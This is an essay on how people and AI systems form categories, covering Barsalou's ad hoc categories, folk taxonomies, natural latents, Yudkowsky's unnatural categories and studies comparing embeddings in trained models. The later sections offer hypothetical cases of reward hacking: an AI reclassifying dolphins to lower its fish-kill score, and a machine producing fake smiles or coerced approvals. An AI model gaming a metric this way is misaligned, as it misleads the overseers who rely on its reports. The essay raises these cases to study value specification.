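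In one of Barsalou's stories, Roy lives in Las Vegas and has double-crossed the Mafia. The category was "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia". Moving to the mountains of South America under a new identity clearly belonged, and staying in Las Vegas clearly did not. Barsalou included a move to Reno as a doubtful case. It is doubtful because the Mafia might find Roy there. Roy's purpose decides what the category is for, but whether moving to Reno belongs in it depends on whether he would be safe there, which is a matter of fact.

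People found the ad hoc categories harder to remember and recognise than the common ones. Barsalou gave three groups of 12 students a list of 48 words, in sets of four. One group's sets came from common categories, another's from ad hoc categories, and the third's were random. Students who had seen common categories later recalled 58% of the words, compared with 42% for ad hoc categories and 33% for random sets. They also recalled at least one word from an average of 9.4 of the 12 common categories, compared with 7.3 for both the ad hoc categories and the random sets.

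In the last experiment, students had to work out what four things had in common. They found this easy for an apple, an orange, a banana and a peach, whether or not they had read a story first. It was harder to say what united moving to a remote part of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico and becoming a drunk in Detroit, but students who had read a story about Roy had little trouble. On a scale where 7 was easiest, students rated ad hoc categories like this one 6.3 on average if they had read the stories and 4.3 if they had not.

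These results support a distinction between categories that people notice unprompted and categories that they notice only when they know the purpose. People who look at fruit will think of the category "fruit" without help, but they have to know about Roy's problem before they can see what his options share. Barsalou claims to have shown only what some ad hoc categories are like, because he chose a few categories by intuition and tested them on small groups of students.

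Goal-derived categories also tend to have a different kind of best example. In 1985, Barsalou found that the best examples of clothes to wear in the snow are the ones that keep people warmest, such as a down jacket, rather than the most average ones. The tree experts' dislike of weeds suggests that everyday categories can also work this way once people have spent years using the things in them.

Barsalou thought that a goal-derived category might become as well established as any other if people used it often enough. One of his ad hoc categories was "things that are poisonous", for which English has had a word for centuries. Gregory Murphy, a psychologist who studies categories, says in the MIT Press Reader's *How We Sort the World* that societies tend to find a label for any category that matters to them. His example is skiers, who seem to have learned to tell kinds of snow apart before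 they had words such as "powder" for them.

### What different cultures agree on

Anthropologists have found that people who live by hunting and farming and people who buy their food in shops divide up nature much more similarly than they would if purposes alone determined categories. In *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge*, Atran, Medin and Ross even say that all societies seem to classify plants and animals in similar ways. In 1966 Jared Diamond reported that the Fore people of New Guinea divided local vertebrates into kinds that corresponded almost perfectly to scientific species.

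Cultures agree most on kinds such as oak, trout or sparrow. The anthropologist Brent Berlin called these "generic" categories and described them as "figuratively crying out to be named". According to Murphy, cultures differ more in their broader and narrower categories. Scientists find it useful to group crabs and millipedes together as arthropods, but people who catch crabs have no use for such a group. Someone who grows corn will distinguish the varieties good for planting from those good only for fodder, while other people just see corn.

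In the same 1996 chapter, Coley and colleagues tested whether people also favour generic categories, such as trout and oak, when they generalise. They asked students at Northwestern University how likely it was that all fish had a certain enzyme if all trout did, along with similar questions about broader and narrower categories. They asked the Itza' Maya comparable questions about diseases of local species. Both groups were confident in generalising to all trout or all oaks, but much less confident about all fish or all trees.

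The researchers had not expected the Northwestern students to treat "trout" as a better category for predictions than "fish". In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had found that students in Berkeley knew a lot about trees and fish in general, but little more about oaks or trout. She therefore thought "tree" and "fish" were the most natural level for them. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later found that experts use narrower categories in their own subject as readily as broader ones, so what seems natural depends partly on experience. But the Northwestern students favored the narrower category despite having hardly any experience with trout.

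Coley and colleagues suspect that the students learned this from language. English speakers call a red oak a kind of oak and an oak a kind of tree, and children learn early that things with the same name tend to share hidden features. If so, the students' answers are weaker evidence for clusters than they seem. The students may have trusted other people's categories without knowing whether they were accurate, while the Itza' could check them against what they saw in the forest.

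Two groups can also agree on a category for different reasons. Michigan students and the Itza' both sorted mammals in ways that matched the scientific classification fairly well, but the students seem to have relied heavily on size, while the Itza' used many features of the animals' bodies and habits. Medin and colleagues mention a more extreme example. Wood ticks, which need blood, respond to almost exactly the animals that people call mammals, but they recognise them by the smell of butyric acid. When features cluster strongly enough, creatures with very different purposes can end up with the same category.

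This helps explain why people argue about "fish" and not about "whale". Whales are an obvious kind, and the sailor, the zoologist and King Solomon would all pick out much the same animals. They disagree about which larger group whales belong to. Cultures differ more in how they form these larger groups, and people expect the members of one to have less in common. Similarly, where work or values changed how the experts in Wisconsin and Chicago sorted things, they mostly moved whole kinds, such as suckers or cottonwoods, from one larger group to another.

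The experiment could not show whether people's purposes also lead them to divide a single species, because each card named a whole kind and could go in only one group. Outside the experiment, some of the participants did make such divisions. European-American fishermen around Shawano, Wisconsin, usually release a large northern pike, which is a prestigious catch, but may take a small one home to eat, so they treat some members of the species as sport and others as food.

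## Which human categories an AI would form by itself, and which it would not

The fishermen, landscapers and Itza' Maya who sorted plants and animals had different purposes, but they all had human eyes and had grown up among people who already had names for the kinds. An AI that learns from its own observations may have neither human eyes nor that upbringing. It will still need a world model, an internal representation it uses to predict what will happen. The two sides of the dispute over whales imply different things about the categories in that model.

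If categories follow clusters, an AI that watches the sea for long enough should come to treat dolphins as a kind, whatever its purpose, because a dolphin's features occur together regardless of the observer. If categories follow human purposes, we have less reason to expect this. Solomon's category *dag* suited a king who had a coastal ministry to run, and an AI without that purpose might divide the same animals in ways that no person would think of.

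Wentworth defends a version of the first prediction, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) breaks it into smaller claims: most minds draw their categories and other summaries from the same fairly small stock, the items in it don't shade into one another, and any sufficiently general mind can learn all of them, much as a person new to snow picks up the concept after seeing it a few times. The main argument for the hypothesis is that distant parts of the world affect each other in only a few ways that anyone can predict. A mouse fleeing from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair. The same would be true of almost any other creature or machine that had to avoid the cat.

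### Two runs of one coin

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this idea precise. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. They call it a natural latent over two sets of observations if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: the two sets of observations are conditionally independent given the latent.
- Redundancy: someone who has only one of the two sets, whichever it is, can work out the latent.

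The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. We can find it by measuring any fair-sized portion of the gas, and once we know it, studying the molecules at one end of the container gives us almost no information about those at the other.

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, which is its probability of landing heads, and that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol flips it 2,000 times and splits the record into two runs of 1,000. If the first run has 700 heads, she should expect about 700 in the second. But if she had known from the start that the bias was 0.7, she would have learned nothing about the second run from the first, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. It meets the redundancy condition only roughly, because she can only estimate the bias from either run alone. For a coin with a bias of 0.7, the two estimates will be within about 0.04 of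 each other 95% of the time.

Wentworth and Lorell measure redundancy using a simpler summary, whether a run has more heads than tails. The two runs usually have the same majority. Someone who has seen only the second run has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 6% of possible coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. For these coins, the majority is close to a 50/50 guess, which carries 1 bit of uncertainty.

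Knowing which side won does not make the runs independent, though. A first run with 990 heads and one with 510 both have a majority of heads, but they lead to very different expectations about the second run. The two runs share about 3.9 bits of information, and the winning side accounts for only about 0.9 of them. The winning side is redundant but does not mediate, so it is not a natural latent.

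### What Wentworth and Lorell proved

Their first theorem connects the two conditions. If one summary mediates between the runs, and another can be worked out from either run alone, then the first summary determines the second, because any information that appears in both runs must have come through whatever connects them. Someone who knows the coin's bias can therefore say which side probably won. With the coin's figures, the theorem guarantees that at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain about the winning side.

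The second theorem is about translating between models. Suppose Alice and Bob have each built a model of the coin, and Alice wants a guarantee that she can calculate her latent from Bob's, whatever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. The "only if" half has a short proof. Bob might memorise the whole first run and use that as his latent. This is allowed, because someone who knows the first run can't learn more about it from the second. Alice must then be able to calculate her latent from the first run alone. Since Bob might have memorised the second run instead, she must be able to calculate it from either run alone, which is the redundancy condition.

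The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observations, that they divide the observations into the same two sets, and that each has a latent that accounts for the whole connection between the sets. Small failures of mediation or redundancy weaken the guarantee only slightly. But the theorem gives no guarantee when a pair of observations has no natural latent, and many pairs have none.

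Dolphins seem to fit the conditions fairly well. Suppose one set of observations is an animal's head and the other is its tail. An expert can identify the species from either. Once the expert knows the species, seeing the head helps little in predicting the tail, except by revealing things like the animal's size and age, which the latent would have to include. So whatever an AI's goals are, if it predicts heads and tails as well as the expert, and its latents explain how they go together, it must hold the information that people express with the word "dolphin".

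"Fish" is more like the winning side of the coin. In the sailors' sense of the word, you can tell from either the head or the tail that an animal is a fish. But knowing that it is a fish does not make the head and tail independent, because a shark's head goes with a shark's tail and a herring's with a herring's. The zoologists' sense has the same problem. By the first theorem, the AI's model will contain enough information to work out whether sailors or zoologists would call the animal a fish, but the AI does not need to use either category itself. Similarly, anthropologists found that people agree more about kinds such as trout than about the larger groups that trout belong to.

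### Dividing a model into concepts

Before Wentworth and Lorell published these proofs, Chan, Lang and Jenner found that several of the arguments for the hypothesis were only sketches. Wentworth had also hoped to show that redundant information takes a particular simple mathematical form. His proof was wrong, and he told them there was an 80% chance that the claim itself was false.

The 2025 theorems fill some of these gaps, but they don't solve a problem that Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate with a rotating gear. Any small patch of the gear is enough to work out the gear's speed and temperature, and therefore also the speed plus the temperature, the speed plus twice the temperature, and endless other mixtures. A mind that stored the temperature and the sum would lose nothing, because it could recover the speed by subtraction. The hypothesis implies that minds will use speed and temperature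 rather than the mixtures, but neither redundancy alone nor the theorems explain why. The theorems show that any two natural latents over the same observations contain the same information, but not how a mind will divide that information into concepts.

The dispute over whales is about a division of this kind, so an AI could meet every condition in the theorems and still group whales either way.

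Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals more directly with how to divide information into concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) describes the theory's aims and methods as similar to those of natural latents. Claude Shannon's information theory studies compression, or how briefly people can record something when a reader must recover all of it. In Eisenstat's theory, the reader has particular questions, and a good record lets the reader answer a typical question by looking up a small part of it. *Condensation and Relevance*, also by Demski, compares the two approaches to the physical processes they are named after, with compression squashing all the information together and condensation sorting it into separate droplets.

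This is a reason to describe the gear by its speed and temperature. If a record instead lists their sum and difference, someone who wants only the temperature has to look up both entries rather than one. But if nearly everyone wanted the sum, the record should list the sum. Purposes still matter in this theory because they determine which questions are typical. An AI that gets a vet's questions might classify whales differently from one that gets a harbour master's.

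### Minds with other senses and other goals

Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that minds share categories almost entirely because the minds themselves are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", although a system with a colour camera in the same place might. Someone who has never encountered a computer has no concept of a laptop. A tarantula exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history won't form a concept of Bulgaria, because its brain is too small. Harwood adds that minds also need similar goals, and that if the natural abstraction hypothesis requires all these similarities, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds think alike.

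Harwood isolates the effect of goals with a game on a six-by-six board of black and white squares. A player moves a cursor around the board and can flip the colour of the square it is on. System A gets a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. System B gets a point for each white square around the rim and each black square in the four-by-four block in the middle. Both have too little memory to store a separate instruction for every square. He expects A to form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "rim" and "middle", although they see the same board in the same way.

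He is probably right about the game, but his board has no clusters for a system to find. The squares are arranged randomly at the start of each round, so the colour of one doesn't predict the colour of any other. When features don't occur together, only goals can determine the categories. Animal features do occur together, and a blowhole predicts flippers whatever goals a system has.

One commenter changed the game by putting both systems on the same board. A now has to predict B's moves, and A's own categories hardly help, because B's goal is for 8 of the 18 squares in the top half to be black and the other 10 to be white. A therefore has to learn "rim" and "middle", even though it gets no points for them. Similarly, an AI that shares a world with people may have no use for the distinction between a weed and a shade tree until it has to predict which trees a landscaper will cut down.

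Another commenter, defending the hypothesis, agreed that minds must live in similar environments but denied that they need similar senses or goals. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet they formed concepts of both once they had instruments and a use for them. According to this commenter, the hypothesis would be refuted if capable, general-purpose systems with different goals failed to converge. A system could in principle do without the shared concepts by simulating every particle, but this would take far too much computation. This reply makes the hypothesis easier to test but also limits it to systems that are good at many things, since a machine that only sorts salmon by weight could do its job without the concept of a salmon.

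In *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, Wentworth answers the more general objection that categories are subjective. He grants that categories exist in people's minds and sometimes differ between people, but he thinks this leaves the amount of agreement unexplained. He compares the agreement to the evolution of crabs from several separate lineages of animals. A biologist who knows that crabs aren't all close relatives will be puzzled by how similar they look, rather than by their differences. People argue about borderline cases of an "agent", for example, but nearly everyone counts humans and leaves out rocks. Babies learn what a word means from one to three examples, which would be far too few if they didn't already divide up the world much as adults do.

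A category can be subjective, meaning that minds create it, without being arbitrary. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Alexander's point about borders makes agreement between minds a coincidence, but a weaker answer to Harwood, because babies and adults have the same kind of brain and the same senses. Wentworth also says that how much people agree is an empirical question, and that they may turn out to agree little about some concepts, likely including "consciousness" and plausibly "human values". He advises testing agreement by asking people for examples, since they are bad at defining their own words.

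The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a position between Harwood's and Wentworth's and illustrates it with dolphins. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs look alike because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid hunt in the same water but look nothing like them, because they have no backbone. Living in water led to the same shape only in animals that already had something in common. If concepts work like this, an AI and a person may form the same concept under similar pressures, such as the need to save memory, and their agreement may be real but disappear when the AI's design or training changes.

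Readers of that essay also returned to the problem of where features come from. One pointed out that colours that form a tight cluster when measured by red, green and blue often don't when measured by hue, saturation and lightness. Another replied that work on natural abstractions avoids this by using information instead of distance. This is correct for a change of scale, which keeps all the information, so independent observations remain independent. But Harwood's black-and-white camera discards some of the information.

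### Categories that depend on what people value

An AI could form the concepts "dolphin" and "temperature" by studying dolphins and gases. Yudkowsky thought other concepts would be much harder to form. In *Unnatural Categories* (2008), he compares a poison that destroys one kidney with a poison that destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. People call only the second fatal. A biologist could predict everything each poison does to the body without classifying either as fatal. People make this distinction because they care far more about a brain than about a kidney.

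Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on the exact values of the people who use it. (Davis later used the word differently, for categories that predict badly.) Yudkowsky's best example is "true happiness". If someone's pleasure centre were constantly stimulated by electrodes, would they be truly happy? People tend to answer according to whether they think such a life would be good, and no brain scan could settle the question for them.

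These categories seem easy in everyday life because hard cases rarely come up. In ancient Greece, nobody was kept breathing in a hospital after most of their brain had been destroyed. An AI that learned "alive" and "dead" from pictures of ancient Greeks could classify every one of them correctly and still have no basis for classifying such a patient. The labels could not reflect the considerations that matter in the new case, because the people who labelled the pictures would not have been thinking about them.

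Yudkowsky applied this to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then using what they had learned to reward more intelligent machines for making people happy. Yudkowsky asked whether a machine rewarded this way might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that the question showed more concern for dramatic effect than for truth. He thought a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that a molecular picture would never fool it.

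In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that the machine could tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile and still put both in the category that earned the reward. Suppose its training examples are three smiles marked "yes" and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked "no". The category "human smiles" fits these examples perfectly, but so does "human smiles and molecular smiley faces". Hibbard finds the second category silly because he knows what he wants the machine to do, and the examples don't contain that knowledge.

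The number of categories that fit a set of examples can be enormous. Suppose things differ in ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible kinds. If someone labels 1,000 of them as inside or outside a category, the learner could still place each of the remaining 24 either way. That leaves 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, categories that agree with every label.

The learner may still choose well despite this count. A child who learns the word "dog" faces the same problem and usually solves it. As Yudkowsky says, the outcome depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some categories over others that fit the examples equally well. A learner that prefers categories with natural gaps around them should do well with "dolphin", because few animals are near the boundary. That preference won't help with "true happiness" if the category's boundary runs through a region with no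 gap.

Even a learner that prefers clusters can find a real cluster other than the one people wanted it to find. Yudkowsky retells a story about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers trained it on 100 photographs, half of them with tanks, and it then classified another 100 without a mistake. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky could not trace the story to a source, and it may not be true.

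### Learning these categories from what people write

The learner in Yudkowsky's essays is trained on little besides labelled pictures. A system trained on human writing is also trained on people's arguments about brain death, pleasure machines and what makes a life go well. To predict what people will write next, it has to model how they use words like "happiness", including in cases that have never occurred. A modern language model can explain, for example, why Hibbard would not want molecular smiley faces.

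A reader of Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argued that the same holds for any system that has to predict people. Treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to guess what they will do, so an efficient model of anything that people strongly influence will probably represent their values. It may even represent values that people profess but fail to live by, since these affect what they say. The reader compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier if you know the right answer.

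Wentworth had written the essay to work out why Yudkowsky was so much more pessimistic than he was. His best guess was that Yudkowsky mostly rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he gave Yudkowsky a 10 to 20% chance of being right. Yudkowsky answered that he would not be surprised to find the concept of an electron inside an AI. He expected AIs and humans to agree less on concepts about what one can do with things, and least on concepts whose boundaries depend on how the thinker's own mind works. One of his examples is "easy to understand", which refers to the effort something takes a human mind. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to effort. He puts human values in the same group.

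Another reader answered that an outsider could learn such concepts by observation. Someone who studied an alien species long enough could predict what the aliens found easy to understand, without finding the same things easy. I think this is right for familiar cases. New cases are harder, because a person can consult their own reactions to them, while an outsider has only the pattern of past reactions.

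One commenter also gave a practical reason to doubt that a powerful AI would lack human concepts altogether. A system that grasped none of them couldn't read our physics books, so it would have to rediscover science through its own experiments, which would take a long time, and it would be poor at manipulating people it didn't understand.

None of this shows that an AI would act on the concepts it has. An anthropologist can predict which foods a community will refuse and still eat them herself. An AI could likewise know exactly where people draw the line around "happiness" while pursuing a goal that ignores it. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, considered whether people should worry less about giving AI the right values, now that GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and respect moral limits fairly well. He said he was not claiming that pessimists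 had predicted AI would fail to understand human values. Their main fear was about what an AI would do with that understanding.

An AI can learn a category's boundary correctly, act on it, and still fail to do what people wanted. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that has learned exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles, and whose goal is to produce them. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles. The machine is still right about what a smile is, but Hibbard wanted people to be happy, and smiles were only a sign of that.

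*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises a related worry about goodness. A person and an AI may agree about every case they have discussed but disagree when the AI searches for the best possible example of a good outcome, because the search tends to lead to unusual cases where nobody has compared their judgments.

### Translating the sailors' rule about fish

An invented example shows what can happen when people give one of their categories to a system that sorts the world differently. Suppose sailors who called all finned swimming animals "fish" made a rule that nobody in their town may kill fish. They knew 80 kinds: 60 ray-finned fishes such as herring, 12 sharks and rays, and 8 whales and dolphins. The town also has 200 kinds of land vertebrates, including gulls, cows and people. The sailors have since died, and the town asks an AI that classifies animals by descent to enforce the rule.

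The AI could keep the old extension and protect the same 80 kinds, dolphins included. It can do this by keeping a list, without changing its own classification. But the list doesn't cover an unfamiliar porpoise that swims into the bay. To decide whether to protect the porpoise, the AI needs to know how the sailors recognised a fish, which it can probably work out from the fins and habitat that the animals on the list share.

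Alternatively, the AI could replace "fish" with the nearest thing in its own scheme. Suppose it looks for the clades, or complete branches of the family tree, that match the sailors' list with the fewest mistakes. The result for dolphins depends on how many groups it may use:

| Number of groups allowed | Best match | Kinds wrongly left out | Dolphins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ray-finned fishes | 20 | Unprotected |
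| Two | Ray-finned fishes; sharks and rays | 8 | Unprotected |
| Three | Ray-finned fishes; sharks and rays; whales and dolphins | 0 | Protected |

If the AI can use only one group, the best choice also depends on which mistakes are worse. The jawed vertebrates include all 80 of the sailors' fish, but also the 200 kinds on land. They become the best group if leaving out a kind the sailors meant to protect is more than ten times as bad as adding one they didn't. The rule would then protect dolphins, but it would also force the town's butcher to close. So even the closest translation within the AI's own scheme can be far from what the sailors meant.

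The AI's third choice is to ask what the rule was for. If the sailors wanted something left to catch the next year, dolphins need protection more than herring do, because a dolphin usually bears one calf at a time. If they disliked cruelty, the rule should cover dolphins and perhaps octopuses, which were never on the list. But if they only wanted plenty of herring, the AI might notice that dolphins eat herring and conclude that the town should kill more dolphins, though all of the sailors would have said that this broke their rule.

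The purpose is therefore a poor reason to override a case that the sailors had clearly settled. It seems best for the AI to keep the sailors' classification of the animals they knew and to use the rule's purpose to classify the ones they didn't. When several purposes fit the rule equally well, as they do here, the AI should ask the people who now live under it. The AI knows which animals the sailors called fish, so the hard part of this translation is deciding what to protect.

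### When the label decides the score

The town might also grade the AI on how few fish its boats kill. Suppose the boats kill 1,000 animals a year, all counted as fish, including 60 dolphins, and the AI both manages the boats and decides what counts as a fish. It can lower its count to 940 by keeping the boats away from dolphins or by reclassifying dolphins as mammals. Reclassifying them is much easier but saves no animals. Like the engineer who extended "blegg" to earn more money, the AI would be moving a category's boundary for gain, but it would be harder to catch because any zoologist would agree that dolphins are mammals.

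Having people apply the label removes this incentive but creates another. In 2004 Hibbard changed his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would help define happiness for the machine. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful machine would then have a reason to produce huge numbers of things that resembled programmers saying yes. His *Unnatural Categories* makes a similar point about a machine that has the goal of making paperclips and must ask its owner what counts as one. "Ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'" are categories too, and the machine could draw their boundaries in ways the owner never imagined. It might count a frightened yes, or a yes from a copy of the owner that it had built to be agreeable.

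The town could deal with the simpler problem by having someone else count the dead animals by species. If the AI then reclassified dolphins, the report would still list 60 dead dolphins, and the townspeople could decide for themselves whether that was acceptable.

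## What has been measured in trained models

Researchers can examine the categories inside a trained model because a neural network turns every input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. These numbers give the input a position in a space like Yudkowsky's Thingspace, except that training sets the dimensions and nobody has labelled them. A model that gives "robin" and "sparrow" nearby positions and "hammer" a distant one has, in effect, grouped the birds. The grouping could come from clusters in the world, from the task that developers trained the model to do, or from the people who wrote the text and took the photographs it learned from.

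### Language models and human categories

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people rated how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing. The researchers used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort each model's embeddings of the items into as many groups as people had used. They scored how well these groups matched the human categories on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

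Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for embeddings of isolated words and about 0.55 at each model's best layer when the word appeared in a short prompt. Size made little difference. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older systems that give each word a single embedding based on the words that often appear near it, scored about as well as recent models.

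The models did much worse at reproducing which members of a category people find typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the researchers checked whether "robin" was closer to "bird" in each model than "penguin" was. For most models, the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2, while BERT's was 0.38. This test covers only embeddings, so a model that encodes typicality in some way other than distance from the word "bird" could fail it and still rank the two birds correctly when asked.

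These results fit best with human text as the source of the categories. Word2Vec learns only which words people use together. People write about robins and sparrows in similar sentences partly because they already class both as birds. But robins and sparrows also live similar lives, so people have similar things to write about them, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The experiment also measures agreement with people rather than accuracy. One of the data sets includes the bat as an atypical bird, so a model that kept bats apart from birds would score lower.

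Shani and colleagues also compared how efficient the two sets of categories were, using a score that adds two costs:

cost = bits the category gives about the item + average squared distance from the category's centre

Dividing eight items into two groups of four takes 1 bit, and dividing them into four pairs takes 2. The other term in the score is Davis's squared error, so the score resembles his problem with a penalty for extra categories. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters had a lower total score than the human categories for every number of groups tested. The researchers conclude that people accept less efficient categories in return for more flexible reasoning.

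This result is weaker than it sounds because the comparison favors the models' groups from the start. K-means forms groups to minimize squared distances, which are one of the two quantities the score penalizes, while people did not form their categories from embeddings. The score also didn't predict how well a model did on a standard test of general knowledge.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the kinds of property, such as sensory or social ones, that people and 21 language models associate with each word. The best model's associations correlated about 0.37 with people's, while the estimated ceiling for agreement between people was about 0.97. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. All of these models learned from human writing, so learning from people's words does not guarantee the same associations. The comparison can't show whether the models differ because they have no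 bodies or because their developers trained them to predict text.

### Vision models that put lizards near plants

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) gave people and vision models sets of three images and asked which was the odd one out. Some sets showed very different kinds of thing, some showed things of the same kind, and some showed two images from one category and one from another. Guessing would match people's usual answer 33% of the time.

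| What the choice depends on | Models before retraining | Models after retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad groups | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The retrained models could score higher than people because the researchers compared each answer with the majority's, and individuals often disagree with the majority.

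Models trained to classify images show the effect of a training purpose most clearly. The largest scored 94% on boundaries between categories but did only about as well as guessing on broad groups. This is to be expected, because its training treated calling a lizard a fern as no worse than calling it a snake. In a smaller classifier, lizards were close to some plants and fruits that they resembled in texture, colour or background. These similarities are real, so the classifier had found a cluster, though people don't use it as a category.

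To change this, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out. They used this "teacher" to label many new image sets, then trained the other models to copy its answers. Those models then represented lizards as more similar to other animals and less similar to plants. They also became more similar to one another, unsurprisingly, since they all had the same teacher.

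Retraining also helped the models with tasks they had not been trained for. When the models had to recognise categories from a single labelled example of each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did up to 9.5 percentage points better on photographs that tend to fool image classifiers.

Davis could cite this as evidence that broad human categories capture something useful for prediction. If "animal" were only a convention, it should not help a model recognise new pictures from so few examples. But people had also chosen the categories in the new tests, including pet breeds and flower types, so the experiment can't show whether human groupings help a model predict the world or mainly how people will label pictures.

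### Do different models converge?

If categories follow clusters in the world, models trained on different kinds of data should represent things more similarly as they improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, of which text and images are both projections. They expect this because fewer solutions work when a model has to do many tasks, larger models are more likely to find the best solution, and networks tend to find simple solutions.

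"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike. It also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, it took the ten images that a vision model placed nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to the image's caption, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

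However, the overlap was small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one pair of models and 1,024 images. That is about 1.35 matches out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that large models can score as similar for reasons unrelated to the world. Some similarity measures give higher scores to embeddings with more dimensions, even when the embeddings are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to match by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, then measured how high the scores remained.

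Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One of the measures, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the images with the pattern among the captions. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the measure based on shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart things are.

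When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of images from 1,024 to 15 million, the score for agreement between vision and language models about the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more images available, a vision model may match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. Agreement between vision and language models held steady as the set grew when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of images instead of the nearest ten.

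They also tested 55 language models to see whether the trend that Huh and colleagues found had continued. The more recent models did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge without becoming more similar to the vision model. Longer captions increased the similarity only up to about 100 to 250 words, so the details missing from short captions don't fully explain the gap. The researchers conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the things within them differently.

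*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) suggests that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, since some use only relations between items while others use distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) use this idea to explain why the studies disagree. If one model places a dolphin, a seal and a cow at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a whale, and another places them at 1, 4 and 9, the models agree on the whale's neighbours but not on the distances. They can therefore pass a weak test that compares neighbours and fail a stronger one that compares distances.

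Shi and colleagues also think both critiques go too far. The ten nearest of 1,024 images are roughly the closest 1%, but the ten nearest of 15 million are the closest 0.00007%, so at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found comes from testing agreement on much closer neighbours. The correction used by Gröger and colleagues can also create the loss of agreement they report, because the chance level for the best match among many layers rises with model size. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, CKA still tended to rise with the size of the language model. They therefore regard convergence on distances as an open question.

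These studies use the word "coarse" differently from Muttenthaler and colleagues. Koepke and colleagues say two models agree at a coarse level if both treat a picture as showing a car, while Muttenthaler and colleagues use the word for broader groupings, such as putting a lizard with a fish and not with a fern. Together, the results suggest that models agree best about categories of intermediate breadth, as people from different cultures do about categories such as trout and oak.

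### Whether models agree because they learned from people

Even perfect agreement between text and image models would not show that they had found categories independent of people. People took most of the photographs, chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. Two models could agree about whales because whales form a cluster in the world or because both models learned from people who group them together.

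*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that developers can't make the training data of today's large models completely independent. It offers some evidence that shared data doesn't fully explain the similarities between models. For example, models trained on very different collections of images are still similar. But nobody has yet separated the effect of shared data from the effect of a shared world, as the paper also acknowledges.

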